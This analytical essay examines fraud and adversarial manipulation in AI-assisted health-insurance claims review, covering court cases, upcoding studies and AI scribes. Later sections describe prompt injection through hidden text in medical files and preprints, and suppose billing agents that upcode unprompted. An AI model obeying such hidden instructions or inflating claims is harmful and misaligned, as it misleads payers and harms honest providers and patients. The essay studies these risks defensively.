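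The difference is deliberate. Doctors' groups and patients have campaigned against wrongful refusals. In the American Medical Association's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*, the association's president accused insurers of using automated systems to deny care in batches with little or no human review. Lawmakers have responded to that complaint. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.

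SB 1120 also reserves the "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed clinician. Read literally, that clause could cover approvals, since deciding that a treatment is necessary is also a determination. But the law explicitly bans software only from making decisions against the patient, and a regulator would have little reason to punish an insurer for approving care too quickly.

Indiana's newer law is narrower. According to ADA News' *State dental insurance reforms continue momentum in 2026 legislative sessions* (2026), a person must review any decision to reduce a medical or dental payment on grounds of medical necessity, so insurers may not rely solely on automated systems. The article mentions no equivalent rule for paying a claim in full. Even the protection against downcoding may not reach many patients, because insurers that run large employers' self-funded plans argue that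 federal law overrides state insurance rules.

Voluntary commitments also restrict automated denials more than automated approvals. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions. Several insurers told NAIC that their vendors may automate approvals but not denials. One insurer mentioned obtaining regulatory approval for automatic approvals "if required", so some states may supervise them, but such supervision does not by itself require a clinician to look at each one.

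Treating refusals and approvals differently makes sense because a wrongful refusal can leave a sick person without care, while a wrongful approval usually costs money that the payer can try to recover. Requiring a clinician for every approval would also bring back the delays that automation is supposed to remove.

But a provider who commits fraud needs only an approval. Suppose software approves 700 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 300 to clinicians. A provider who alters an image is trying to move a request from the 300 to the 700, which no law discussed here requires anyone to look at. If the attempt fails, a clinician reviews the request, as would have happened without the alteration.

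Automatic approval is not always final. WISeR's approvals are provisional, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. An audit can expose the fraud if it compares the image with other evidence, but an auditor who only runs the same software on the same file will get the same wrong answer.

The rules on refusals give more protection against the dishonest insurer imagined by Finlayson and colleagues, which alters photographs of patients' eyes to avoid paying for surgery. A clinician would have to confirm each refusal, and could notice signs of disease that the software had missed. But if doctors sign refusals at a rate of one a second, as the suit against Cigna alleges, they could easily miss those signs too.

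## How images are already used to cheat insurers

Providers were using medical images to support false claims long before any insurer let software read them. If Lungren was right that there are easier frauds than attacking a classifier, we would expect cheats to first try damaging a patient's body, borrowing another patient's scan or misreporting a genuine one. Cases from the United States, China and India fit this prediction, though some of the methods are easy only for someone who already treats patients or owns a laboratory.

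### A dermatologist who read his own slides

Finlayson and colleagues used the case of Michael Rosin, a Florida dermatologist, to explain why an insurer might distrust skin surgery. Rosin specialised in Mohs surgery, in which the surgeon cuts away a skin cancer one thin layer at a time, examining each layer under a microscope and stopping when the edge is clear of cancer. Medicare pays more for Mohs surgery than for other ways of removing skin cancer, and it pays extra for each additional stage. The surgeon who decides to cut also reads the tissue that shows whether the cutting was justified.

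Between September 1998 and May 2005, the dermatologist Michael Rosin reported cancer in all but about 34 of 5,980 biopsies (99.43%), according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Michael A. Rosin* (2008). He billed Medicare for 4,118 Mohs surgeries and performed four stages in 98.93% of them. Former employees testified that they had replaced the skin on one slide with gum and on another with styrofoam, and that Rosin diagnosed cancer on both. He denied reviewing such slides, and his lawyers showed that several of these witnesses had stolen from him.

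A statistician drew a random sample of 70 slides for the trial. The experts disagreed about which ones showed cancer, but agreed that the slides were substandard and many were unreadable. As far as the court's account shows, Medicare had paid based on Rosin's billing, and outside experts saw the slides only after the investigation began.

A patient, Ellen Murray, was the first to become suspicious. Rosin had operated on her seven times for growths that experts later found were not cancerous. She spoke to his office manager, Carolyn Ferrara, according to the law firm Baron & Budd's press release *Two Sarasota women rewarded for helping convict dermatologist of Medicare fraud* (2008). Ferrara then sued under a law that lets a private person act on the government's behalf and share the money recovered. A jury convicted Rosin on all 70 counts. The judge sentenced him to 22 years and ordered him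 to repay about $3.7 million and forfeit the same amount again.

The case shows a weakness in one safeguard in the mole scenario, the pathologist's report, because Rosin wrote his own pathology reports. He didn't need to doctor images because he could report cancer whatever the slide showed. If Medicare had run its own classifier on his slides, he would have had a reason to tamper with them.

### A dentist who broke the teeth first

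Dental insurers often ask for images, and Scott Charmoli, the only dentist at a practice in Jackson, Wisconsin, sent them genuine ones. From 2015 he talked patients into crowns they did not need, broke their teeth with his drill, and photographed and X-rayed the damage. Insurers assumed that the images showed the teeth before treatment and paid, according to *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2022).

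Each of Charmoli's images showed the right patient's tooth, and the tooth really was broken, but the image falsely implied that the damage came before he started drilling. Neither a search for duplicates nor a comparison with the camera's original file would have found anything wrong. An accurate classifier would have helped Charmoli, because it would have confirmed the damage. A dentist has to grind a tooth down to fit a crown anyway, so the extra drilling added little work.

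Charmoli placed more than 700 crowns every year from 2015 to 2019, including more than 1,000 in both 2015 and 2016. One insurer's data ranked him at or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists every year from 2016 to 2019. That ranking alone could not show fraud, since one dentist in 20 ranks that high in any year. Insurers initially refused some of his claims, and he responded with false statements.

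The dentist who bought the practice in 2019 discovered the fraud after finding the number of crowns in the records hard to believe, according to Quick Country, a radio station's website. This is a weak source, but the prosecutors' announcements do not credit any insurer with the discovery. A jury convicted Charmoli in March 2022 of five counts of fraud and two of making false statements. In July the judge sentenced him to 54 months in prison, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 months' imprisonment* (2022). He also had to forfeit just over $1 million.

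### Whether a reading can be false

Federal prosecutors accused Richard Paulus, a cardiologist in Ashland, Kentucky, of billing for stents that patients did not need. A stent is a small mesh tube that props an artery open. Paulus performed huge numbers of angiograms, which are X-rays of the heart's arteries taken after an injection of dye. If an angiogram shows that an artery is at least 70% blocked, a cardiologist may insert a stent without further tests. If the blockage is between 50% and 70%, another test should confirm the need. Prosecutors alleged that Paulus did not alter the images, but saw mild blockages and recorded them as severe.

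The stored angiograms became the main evidence against him. After an anonymous complaint in 2008, a cardiologist reviewed 19 of them for a Medicare contractor and found that seven showed too little blockage to justify a stent. The insurer Anthem picked 11 at random, and its reviewer rejected at least half of the stents. A doctor who exaggerates a reading therefore leaves behind an image that a reviewer can use to challenge the reading.

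In 2016 a jury convicted Paulus on 11 counts and acquitted him on five. The trial judge then set the convictions aside, reasoning that cardiologists disagree so often about angiograms that a reading is an opinion, which can be neither true nor false. In 2018 a federal appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the degree of blockage is a fact, even if doctors measure it imprecisely. A doctor who sees 30% blockage and deliberately writes 80% to bill for a more expensive procedure has committed fraud, and the jury has to decide whether the doctor did that or misread the angiogram by mistake.

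The appeals court later threw out Paulus's conviction and five-year sentence. Consultants hired by the hospital had reviewed 1,049 of his cases and flagged 75, about 7%, as unnecessary, whereas the government's consultants had objected to 146 of 496, about 30%. The defence knew about the 75 but not the other 974. The lower rate fits occasional error or honest disagreement better than systematic fraud, and McKeague (2020), in *United States v. Paulus*, wrote for the court that withholding it had made the trial unfair. The court did not revisit its ruling that a reading can be false.

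At a second trial, in 2023, jurors acquitted Paulus on one count and the judge declared a mistrial on the other ten, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Partial mistrial for Kentucky doc accused of unneeded surgeries to defraud insurers*. Prosecutors then abandoned the case, and Becker's ASC Review's *Cardiologist's fraud case dismissed* gives Paulus's agreement to retire his medical licence as one reason. His lawyers' statement, PR Newswire's *Federal Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kentucky Cardiologist* (2024), dates the dismissal to 4 January 2024 and calls the case an attempt to criminalise disagreement between doctors. Because Paulus has no standing conviction, his case is evidence about the law rather than an example of proven fraud.

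Prosecutors also failed in their case against Lauren Rosecan, a Florida retina specialist whom they accused of falsely diagnosing eight patients with a tumour behind the retina. The jury took two hours to acquit Rosecan of all 22 counts, the Miami Herald reported.

These outcomes matter for borderline images, where Finlayson and colleagues expected perturbation to be most useful. A dishonest doctor can exaggerate the reading of a borderline scan without altering the file, and a prosecutor must then prove what the doctor believed. Calculated noise in the file would be physical evidence of intent. As long as the payer accepts the doctor's reading, exaggerating it is easier and safer than perturbing the image.

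But if the payer's software reads the scan itself, the claim no longer depends on the percentage in the doctor's report, so exaggerating that percentage doesn't work. The most common objection to the perturbation scenario is that simpler lies are available. That objection is therefore weakest for the kind of system that Finlayson and colleagues predicted.

### Scans of people nobody scanned

In 2024 a radiologist at Wuxi Hongqiao Hospital, in eastern China, exposed imaging records for people who had never had a scan there. Wang (2024) reported in *Wuxi hospital probed for insurance fraud* that the national health insurance authority sent inspectors without warning after the story reached the news. The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud*, a short local news item, adds that several patients had almost identical CT images and that one machine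 had apparently performed two MRI scans in a minute.

If that is right, staff had probably copied existing scans, a form of image substitution. A hospital has thousands of real scans on file, so it has no need to invent one. It is unclear whether the insurance fund looked at any images before it paid, but a copied scan could still have been useful to show an auditor.

*Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud* (Wang, 2024) reports that the authority put the suspected fraud at nearly 22.3 million yuan, about $3.2 million. Roughly half of it came from fabricated medical records. The hospital had also used free check-ups to coax insured people who were not ill into posing as inpatients. Local authorities fined the hospital 58.95 million yuan and revoked its licence, according to *Wuxi hospital fined and shut down due to illegal use of funds* (Zou, 2024). Officials told Global Times that 15 people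 were under "criminal coercive measures", a term that covers both detention and bail.

Other frauds in China did not involve images. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, describes a medical sales representative who falsified genetic test reports so that patients would qualify for reimbursement. A court sentenced the representative to nine months in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan.

Hospitals in India's AB PM-JAY scheme have more reason to reuse pictures, because the payer requires them. Every claim needs supporting documents and a photograph of the patient in bed before payment, according to the record of India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2022). India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament in *Fraudulent Claims and Monitoring Mechanism Under AB-PMJAY* (2025) that the claims system automatically flags images or documents that appear in more than one claim. The ministry's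 *Measures taken to prevent misuse of AB-PMJAY Scheme* (February 2025) lists image classification and de-duplication among its tools, and says auditors follow up suspected cases from their desks or at the hospital.

Neither document names a hospital that reused an image or counts how many did. The ministry reported that the scheme had rejected 356,000 claims worth 6.43 billion rupees, but this total also covers upcoding, impersonation and treatment that never took place. A later statement, *Update on Strengthening of PM-JAY Implementation* (2025), reports violations at 3,167 hospitals. That figure is the sum of 1,114 hospitals expelled, 549 suspended and 1,504 fined, so any hospital that received two of these penalties may be counted twice.

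Based on the published totals, the average rejected claim was worth about 18,000 rupees and the average fine was about 811,000. As a rough estimate, if every false claim were paid unless it led to a fine, fines alone would make cheating unprofitable only if more than about 2% of false claims led to one. Expulsion from the scheme would cost a hospital much more than a fine.

### Generated and edited images

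A fraudster could evade checks for duplicate images by using a program that generates new ones. In *Jekyll* (2020), Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues demonstrated a system that altered a real patient's chest X-ray or retinal photograph to show a disease of the attacker's choice, while the rest of the image still looked like that patient's. The altered images misled both medical professionals and diagnostic software, and the researchers named fraudulent claims as a danger.

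In 2020 such a forgery required someone to train a specialised model. General chatbots can now produce X-rays on request. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) showed 17 radiologists a mix of real X-rays and ones made by ChatGPT. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes before being told about them. Once they knew, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. A payer's reviewer normally has no such warning, and is judging whether a tooth or a bone is damaged, not whether the X-ray is real.

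An X-ray generated from scratch might look real but lack the patient's old fillings or a healed fracture, and an insurer with earlier images could notice. Editing one of the patient's real images avoids this mismatch. Jekyll avoided it this way, and the editors that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 often can too.

Edited or generated scans add a step to the escalation that Finlayson and colleagues predicted, from swapped images to invisible noise. The payer in India's scheme already searches for swapped images, so the obvious next step for a hospital trying to avoid detection is to submit an edited or generated scan. Adding invisible noise would become worthwhile only if the payer learned to detect those scans too.

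Insurers and their suppliers warn that criminals are already using AI forgery. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) quotes Kurt Spear, who leads financial investigations at the insurer Highmark. He says the industry had expected criminals to use AI against it, and "now we're starting to see that". An executive at Pindrop, which sells voice authentication, describes customers that received 15,000 automated calls in a couple of months. The National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association, an industry body, says AI can falsify medical records and invent patients.

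None of these warnings includes an actual case of a forged scan. The only criminal case in Recamara's article involves audio recordings. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged two executives of Pakistani marketing companies with using AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. According to the charges, the recordings supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims. If the charges are true, the forgers faked recordings because their scheme required proof of consent rather than proof of disease.

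There is no well-documented case of anyone submitting a generated or digitally edited medical image with a health insurance claim, though tests show that a forgery could get past a reviewer.

### Where cheats intervene

| Case | What was false | What the payer saw | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosin | The reading of tissue slides | Claims that relied on his diagnoses | A patient and the office manager | 22 years in prison |
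| Charmoli | The condition of the tooth | Genuine images of damage he had caused | Apparently the buyer of the practice | 54 months in prison |
| Paulus | Allegedly, the reading of angiograms | Claims for stents, and later the angiograms | An anonymous complaint, then audits | Conviction overturned, charges dropped |
| Wuxi Hongqiao | Records of scans, and apparently whose scans they were | Fabricated records | The hospital's own radiologist | Fine and loss of licence |
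| AB PM-JAY hospitals | Whose image it was | The same image in several claims | Automatic flags and audits | No separate figures |

The proven frauds took place before the image was taken, at the microscope, or when someone attached a scan to a patient's name. No account of these cases mentions a calculated perturbation, and none of the cheats needed one. Rosin's payer relied on his word, and Charmoli's images were persuasive because they showed real damage. In India, software does compare images, but only to look for copies.

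Lungren's prediction therefore holds for every case here, but providers do adapt their fraud to whatever evidence the payer demands. Charmoli, for example, produced images because insurers wanted them as proof. This fits the part of Finlayson and colleagues' argument about how providers behave.

### What the absence of known cases can prove

A successful perturbation leaves a normal-looking image and a paid claim, so nobody may ever discover it. How much the lack of known cases proves depends on how often one would become public. If there have been $n$ attacks, and each independently has a probability $q$ of becoming publicly known, the chance of hearing about none of them is

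$$P(\text{no known cases}) = (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, 100 attacks would have a 37% chance of leaving no public trace, and 300 would have a 5% chance. The lack of cases would then be good evidence against 300 attacks but poor evidence against 100. If $q$ were 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 attacks for the chance of no public trace to fall to 5%. If $q$ were zero, the lack of cases would not be evidence of how many attacks had occurred.

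The real cases suggest that $q$ is above zero, because most of them came to light without anyone spotting a flaw in an image. An office manager, a hospital radiologist and the buyer of a dental practice could all see how the provider worked. Staff could also notice a dentist who ran every X-ray through a strange program before sending it. Even if a reviewer cannot see the added noise, colleagues can still see the work, and the accounts still show an unusual number of procedures.

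Known cases make detection look more reliable than it is, since they include only people who were caught. Rosin diagnosed cancer in nearly every biopsy and Charmoli placed over 1,000 crowns in a year, yet both continued for years. A dentist who altered five borderline X-rays a year would not produce such unusual numbers, and could do it alone after the staff had gone home.

Estimates of health care fraud are also too uncertain to show whether thousands of image attacks have gone undetected. Recamara quotes one industry body's estimate of up to $480 billion in annual losses and another's of about $105 billion.

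Until recently there were almost no image-based approvals to attack, which explains the lack of cases more simply than good concealment does. An insurer that approved crowns automatically from X-rays could look for attacks by randomly sampling approved claims and comparing each submitted image with the original file on the dentist's machine.

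## Codes, notes and hidden text

Codes reach the payer's software with almost every claim, which is why Finlayson shifted the emphasis of the *Science* article toward billing. Researchers can also measure code manipulation far better than image manipulation, because payers keep the codes from every claim.

### Why codes and words are easier to manipulate than pixels

A visit to the doctor has no single correct description, whereas an altered photograph of a mole differs from a single original. Since 2021, American billing rules have let doctors set the level of an office visit by either the difficulty of the medical decision or the total time spent. If a doctor spends 32 minutes on a patient with one stable long-term illness, the decision may support only code 99213, while the time supports 99214, which pays more. Both codes are truthful, as were both versions of the claim in the Endocrine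 Society's advice on metabolic syndrome.

Hospitals have a similar choice when they code an admission. Payers usually pay one price per admission, set by its diagnosis-related group, a category based on the patient's main illness and treatment. Adding a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the admission into a higher-paying group. Medicare publishes the rules for its groups, so a billing department can learn how they work without attacking the system, which gives it something close to white-box access.

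A payer's response to a claim shows what it paid for each service and gives a standard reason for any refusal. The clinicians Finlayson spoke to rarely saw this feedback, but a billing office sees all of it. A hospital that sends thousands of similar claims can learn which combinations of codes a payer accepts without submitting any claims as a test.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that software could search for the combination of codes that pays most or is least likely to be refused. They also suggested that billing teams could use such methods to upcode on a larger scale without alerting fraud detectors. If 20 optional diagnoses all truly apply to a patient, there are $2^{20}$, or just over a million, ways to include or omit them, and a computer can quickly check all of them against published rules.

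Doctors can easily change the wording of a note because writing it is their job, and there is nothing earlier to check it against unless someone recorded the visit.

### Upcoding before generative AI

Hospitals were billing for sicker patients well before they had language models. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, analysed all-payer hospital records from five states. The number of stays coded at the highest severity rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019. After adjusting for patient and hospital characteristics and length of stay, Crespin and colleagues estimated that the rise would have been 13% if coding habits had not changed. They linked the difference to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private plans and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

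The estimate is what remains after the adjustments, so it includes any real worsening in patients' health that the adjustments missed. Crespin and colleagues also use "upcoding" more broadly than fraud investigators do. They apply the term even when a hospital starts recording genuine complications it used to leave out.

In Medicare Advantage, insurers have a similar incentive to record more diagnoses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the body that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that the government will spend $76 billion more on the programme's members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Part of that comes not from upcoding but from what USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* describes as favourable selection, in which plans receive an average payment for people who would have cost less than average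 anyway. The industry disputes the part attributed to coding. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for a group that promotes Medicare Advantage, cites a CMS analysis that found a difference in coding of only 1.5% to 2%.

### What AI scribes and coding tools add

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. A coding tool scans the note, test results and older records, and proposes diagnoses to bill for. Vendors first promoted scribes as a way to spare doctors evenings of paperwork. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe a shift towards promoting them as a way to raise revenue, and cite a funding announcement in which one vendor said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

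The best comparison of physicians who use AI scribes with those who don't comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers followed 1,565 physicians through 1.2 million visits, according to Digital Health Insights. Those with scribes billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price a doctor's work, worth about $3,044 per physician a year. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, a 2.8% increase, so part of the gain came from extra work. A. Jay Holmgren, who led the study, told UCSF that it was still unclear how much came from additional services and how much from changes in coding.

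Payers denied the two groups' claims at the same rate. UCSF took this as a sign that the notes met payers' standards, but payers pay most claims without reading the notes, so the equal rates do not show that the notes were accurate. The physicians who used the scribes had chosen to adopt them early, and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

Other estimates of the gain are much larger. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports on a Peterson Health Technology Institute study in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. One vendor advertises $13,000.

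Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six health systems that had publicly announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. These increases cannot be confidently attributed to scribes because Trilliant Health did not compare the six systems with systems that had no scribes, scribes were not yet common for most of the period, and billing rules changed in 2021.

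Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. But false codes could increase everywhere without a conspiracy if several vendors each design a tool to find billable diagnoses and busy doctors accept most of the tools' suggestions.

An insurer study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), analysed hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members, from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where coded complexity grew fastest, the share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals, it rose by 4.2 percentage points.

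They then examined anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity admissions coded with it rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the start there was about one transfusion for every five coded cases. Had that ratio held, the transfusion rate would have reached about 2.5%.

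A later study by the same insurers' association estimated that more intensive coding added $942 million in costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Of this, $653 million came from secondary conditions. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of partial blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. The association's companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total comes to less than $5 per person a year.

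Neither study measured how much AI the hospitals were using. Wennberg and colleagues inferred a connection from the timing and public announcements. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports that one hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced its use of AI, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. But a hospital that buys coding software may also hire consultants or retrain its staff, and one example cannot separate these effects.

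In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated and says that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler care has moved out of hospitals. This is plausible for many admissions but not for childbirth, which has not moved to outpatient clinics and does not involve elderly patients. Vendors argue more convincingly that doctors have under-documented their patients' conditions for years and that the tools are correcting this (LaPointe, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026).

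### How to tell more complete coding from false coding

Both sides can be describing the same numbers accurately. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who have a condition, $s$ the share of those patients whose claims include it, and $f$ the share of patients without the condition whose claims include it anyway. The share of all claims with the diagnosis is then

$$b = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

More complete coding raises $s$, and false coding raises $f$. A count of billing codes can measure only $b$, which rises in either case.

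Recorded anaemia among mothers at the fast-growing hospitals rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, which could reflect more complete recording or false diagnoses. If 12.3% truly had anaemia throughout, the hospitals went from recording a third of cases to recording all of them. If only 4.0% had it, about two-thirds of the later diagnoses were false. Hospitals with slower growth recorded anaemia in about 8% of admissions, so more complete recording could explain roughly half of the rise.

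When recorded anaemia rises but transfusion rates stay flat, the new cases are either less severe or not real, and the rates alone cannot show which. Doctors normally treat mild anaemia with iron, so a hospital that began recording mild cases truthfully would also report more anaemia with few extra transfusions.

Chart reviews give stronger evidence. One of the insurers audited a hospital system whose rate of anaemia diagnoses in maternity admissions had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria, according to the insurer's executive quoted by Wennberg and colleagues. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of all mothers had a coded diagnosis that met the criteria, and more than 18.8% had one that did not. The hospital system's coding may therefore have become slightly more complete but much less accurate. However,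 the insurer chose an extreme case, employed the doctor who reviewed the charts, and did not publish how many were reviewed.

| Test | If coding is more complete | If coding is false | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The newly coded patients receive care for the condition | Treatment does not change | Mild cases may need little treatment |
| Chart audit | Most new diagnoses meet clinical criteria | Many do not | Software may have written the chart as well as the code |
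| Recording of the visit | The recording supports the note | The note contains things nobody said or did | Test results and examinations may not be spoken aloud |
| Later health | The newly coded patients have the expected complications | They do as well as similar patients without the diagnosis | Some conditions have few later effects |

Zapzalka and colleagues used the last of these tests to estimate false diagnoses in Medicare data. AI scribes have now made the third test practical, and Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. These audits work only if the provider keeps the recording.

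A study that combined a chart audit with staggered adoption would be more informative than any of those above. Researchers could audit random charts from hospitals before and after they bought a tool, and from similar hospitals that had not bought one, without telling reviewers which group each chart came from. They would also need to audit charts without the diagnosis, because vendors say their tools find missed cases. GAO, the US government's auditor, considers the accuracy of scribes and coding tools difficult to verify and their overall effect on spending uncertain.

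### Automatic downcoding and the race it feeds

Payers have begun to act before better studies are available. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many claims for the two highest levels of office visit by one level, unless the records clearly supported the higher code. Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews.

This response treats a long note as evidence of a difficult visit, but a scribe can supply long notes. Suppose a payer receives 100 claims for level-four visits, of which 80 are correct and 20 are inflated. Sixty of the correct claims and 15 of the inflated ones have thorough notes. If the payer reduces every claim without a thorough note, it corrects five inflated claims but underpays 20 correct ones, which gives the honest doctors who filed them a good reason to buy a scribe.

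Doctors who code honestly can lose income even if payers never question their claims. If most providers' billed severity rises by 10%, a payer can keep its spending level by cutting all its rates by about 9%. Providers who adopted the tools then earn about what they did before, while a practice that changed nothing loses about 9% of its income. Dai and colleagues expect this to happen as contracts come up for renewal, with small practices and clinics for poor patients most at risk. Polsky, a co-author, told Advisory Board (2026) that the winners would be "the most sophisticated providers".

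Both sides then pay for software whose effects largely cancel out. Dai and colleagues suggest that regulators require payers to publish their criteria for downcoding and let providers appeal. Published criteria would be fairer to honest doctors but also easier for coding tools to target. Any automated judge raises the same conflict. The usual compromise is to publish the rule but audit a random sample of the claims that satisfy it.

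### Would a billing agent upcode if it paid?

So far, a doctor or coder usually has to approve what the software suggests. If providers let language models prepare and submit claims on their own, how those models respond to incentives would matter. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper about financial markets, considers this case in an appendix. In its scenario, providers' agents push billing up, payers' agents push payments down, and each side learns from the other's latest behaviour. The paper argues that bills, denials and administrative costs could all rise as a result, and that testing either agent alone would not reveal this.

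The danger depends on whether agents make the same mistakes. If each of $n$ hospitals makes coding errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two hospitals have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If 1,000 hospitals make independent coding errors, their average error typically varies only about 3% as much as a single hospital's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, as they might if the hospitals all used models from a few vendors, the average varies 55% as much, and adding more hospitals would barely reduce that. A shared tendency to choose higher codes would not average out at all.

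*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) simulates hospitals that adapt to payment rules. The simulation includes patients' true complexity, so the researchers can measure how far billing departs from it and identify who is responsible, such as a coder who upcodes or an administrator who sets the incentives.

Both papers assume that agents pursue revenue. To test this, researchers could give a commercial model the same recorded visits under two sets of instructions, one asking for accurate codes and the other adding that the clinic is short of money or rewards higher billing. Expert coders would then judge the claims without knowing which instructions the model had received. An increase in truthful but previously omitted codes would support the vendors, while an increase in codes that the recording contradicts would be upcoding, even if nobody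 at the clinic had asked for it.

### Attacks on claims data and clinical notes

The earliest adversarial examples were text. Finlayson and colleagues trace the first formal description to a 2004 study of spammers, who got past filters by adding harmless text or replacing suspicious words with synonyms. Spammers only had to see which messages arrived and didn't need access to the filter's internals.

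Finlayson and colleagues cited *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) to support their claim that synonyms could fool an opioid risk model. *TextBugger* attacked programs that judge the tone of film reviews and detect abusive comments. One of its black-box attacks succeeded against Amazon's commercial text service on every film review tested. However, many of its changes were deliberate misspellings, which a spelling checker could undo, and results on film reviews are a poor guide to how a medical model would respond.

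Attacks on patients' data have assumed different levels of access to the target model. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models*, used a white-box method to find the smallest changes to hospital measurements that would reverse a model's prediction. Eniolade's AI agents also had access to the model they attacked, whereas Pang and Li deceived an insurance fraud detector without it.

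Pang and Li's result is the most relevant to payers, but changing a number in an insurance record, such as a date, a charge or a blood test result, can make the claim false, and a later audit can check it against other records. A realistic test would limit the attacker to changes a truthful provider could make, such as choosing among codes that all apply. The attack would probably succeed less often, but the test would measure the kind of manipulation that is hardest to punish.

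A provider willing to lie can commit fraud without an adversarial method. Recamara notes that a single prompt can now produce records for a procedure that never took place. These records can be internally consistent and include every fact the payer's policy requires. Software that reads only the record cannot detect that the patient was never there.

### Instructions hidden in medical records

A language model receives its instructions and the document it is reviewing as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions to the model in the document. This can work without the attacker knowing the model's weights or calculating anything.

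Clusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 prompt injection attempts on four commercial models that read both text and medical images. They placed instructions in the models' inputs, including text within the images that a person would be unlikely to notice. All four models could be misled into giving harmful answers by someone with only an ordinary user's access. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist instructions in the material they read. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the underlying problem remains because a model still has to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only assess.

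The damage an injected instruction could do depends on what the payer lets its model decide. Some insurers use software to extract facts from a record and then apply fixed rules. An instruction to approve the request would not affect those rules, but one that changed an extracted fact might change the result. A model that reads the whole file and recommends a decision is more exposed. The risk is lower when a model only finds passages for a nurse, because the nurse reads them.

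Whether hidden text reaches the payer's software also depends on the file format. White text on a white page disappears when the page is faxed, but an electronic document can carry text that software reads and people do not see. The national standard for claims attachments that takes effect in 2028 will move more records from fax to electronic documents. Hidden text in those records could reach payers' software unless payers convert each page to an image and read only what is visible.

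There is little evidence from actual claims. The examples of AI-enabled fraud that Recamara reports from the National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association do not include hidden instructions. This is weak evidence that claims do not contain them, because a payer that never looked for hidden text would have none to report.

### What researchers did when AI began to review their papers

Academics have already used hidden text to try to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions in 17 research preprints, mostly in computer science, from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were for any AI reading the paper to review it favourably or leave out its faults. The text was white or too small to read, so human reviewers would not have noticed it.

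One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a response to "lazy reviewers" who used AI where the rules forbade it. This resembles Slee's idea of a workaround, since the professor thought AI should not have been judging the paper at all. But the instruction to praise the paper also benefits the author, and a request for a harmless odd phrase could have caught a reviewer using AI. A co-author of another paper, at the South Korean university KAIST, called the hidden text inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper.

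These were ordinary professionals with reputations to lose, and they manipulated a model because doing so took one sentence and no skill. The episode supports Finlayson's prediction about behaviour better than any experiment on image classifiers does. It cannot show how common such behaviour is, because seventeen papers are a tiny fraction of those posted in a year and reporters could find only the instructions they thought to search for. Computer scientists were also more likely than most doctors to know that the trick might work.

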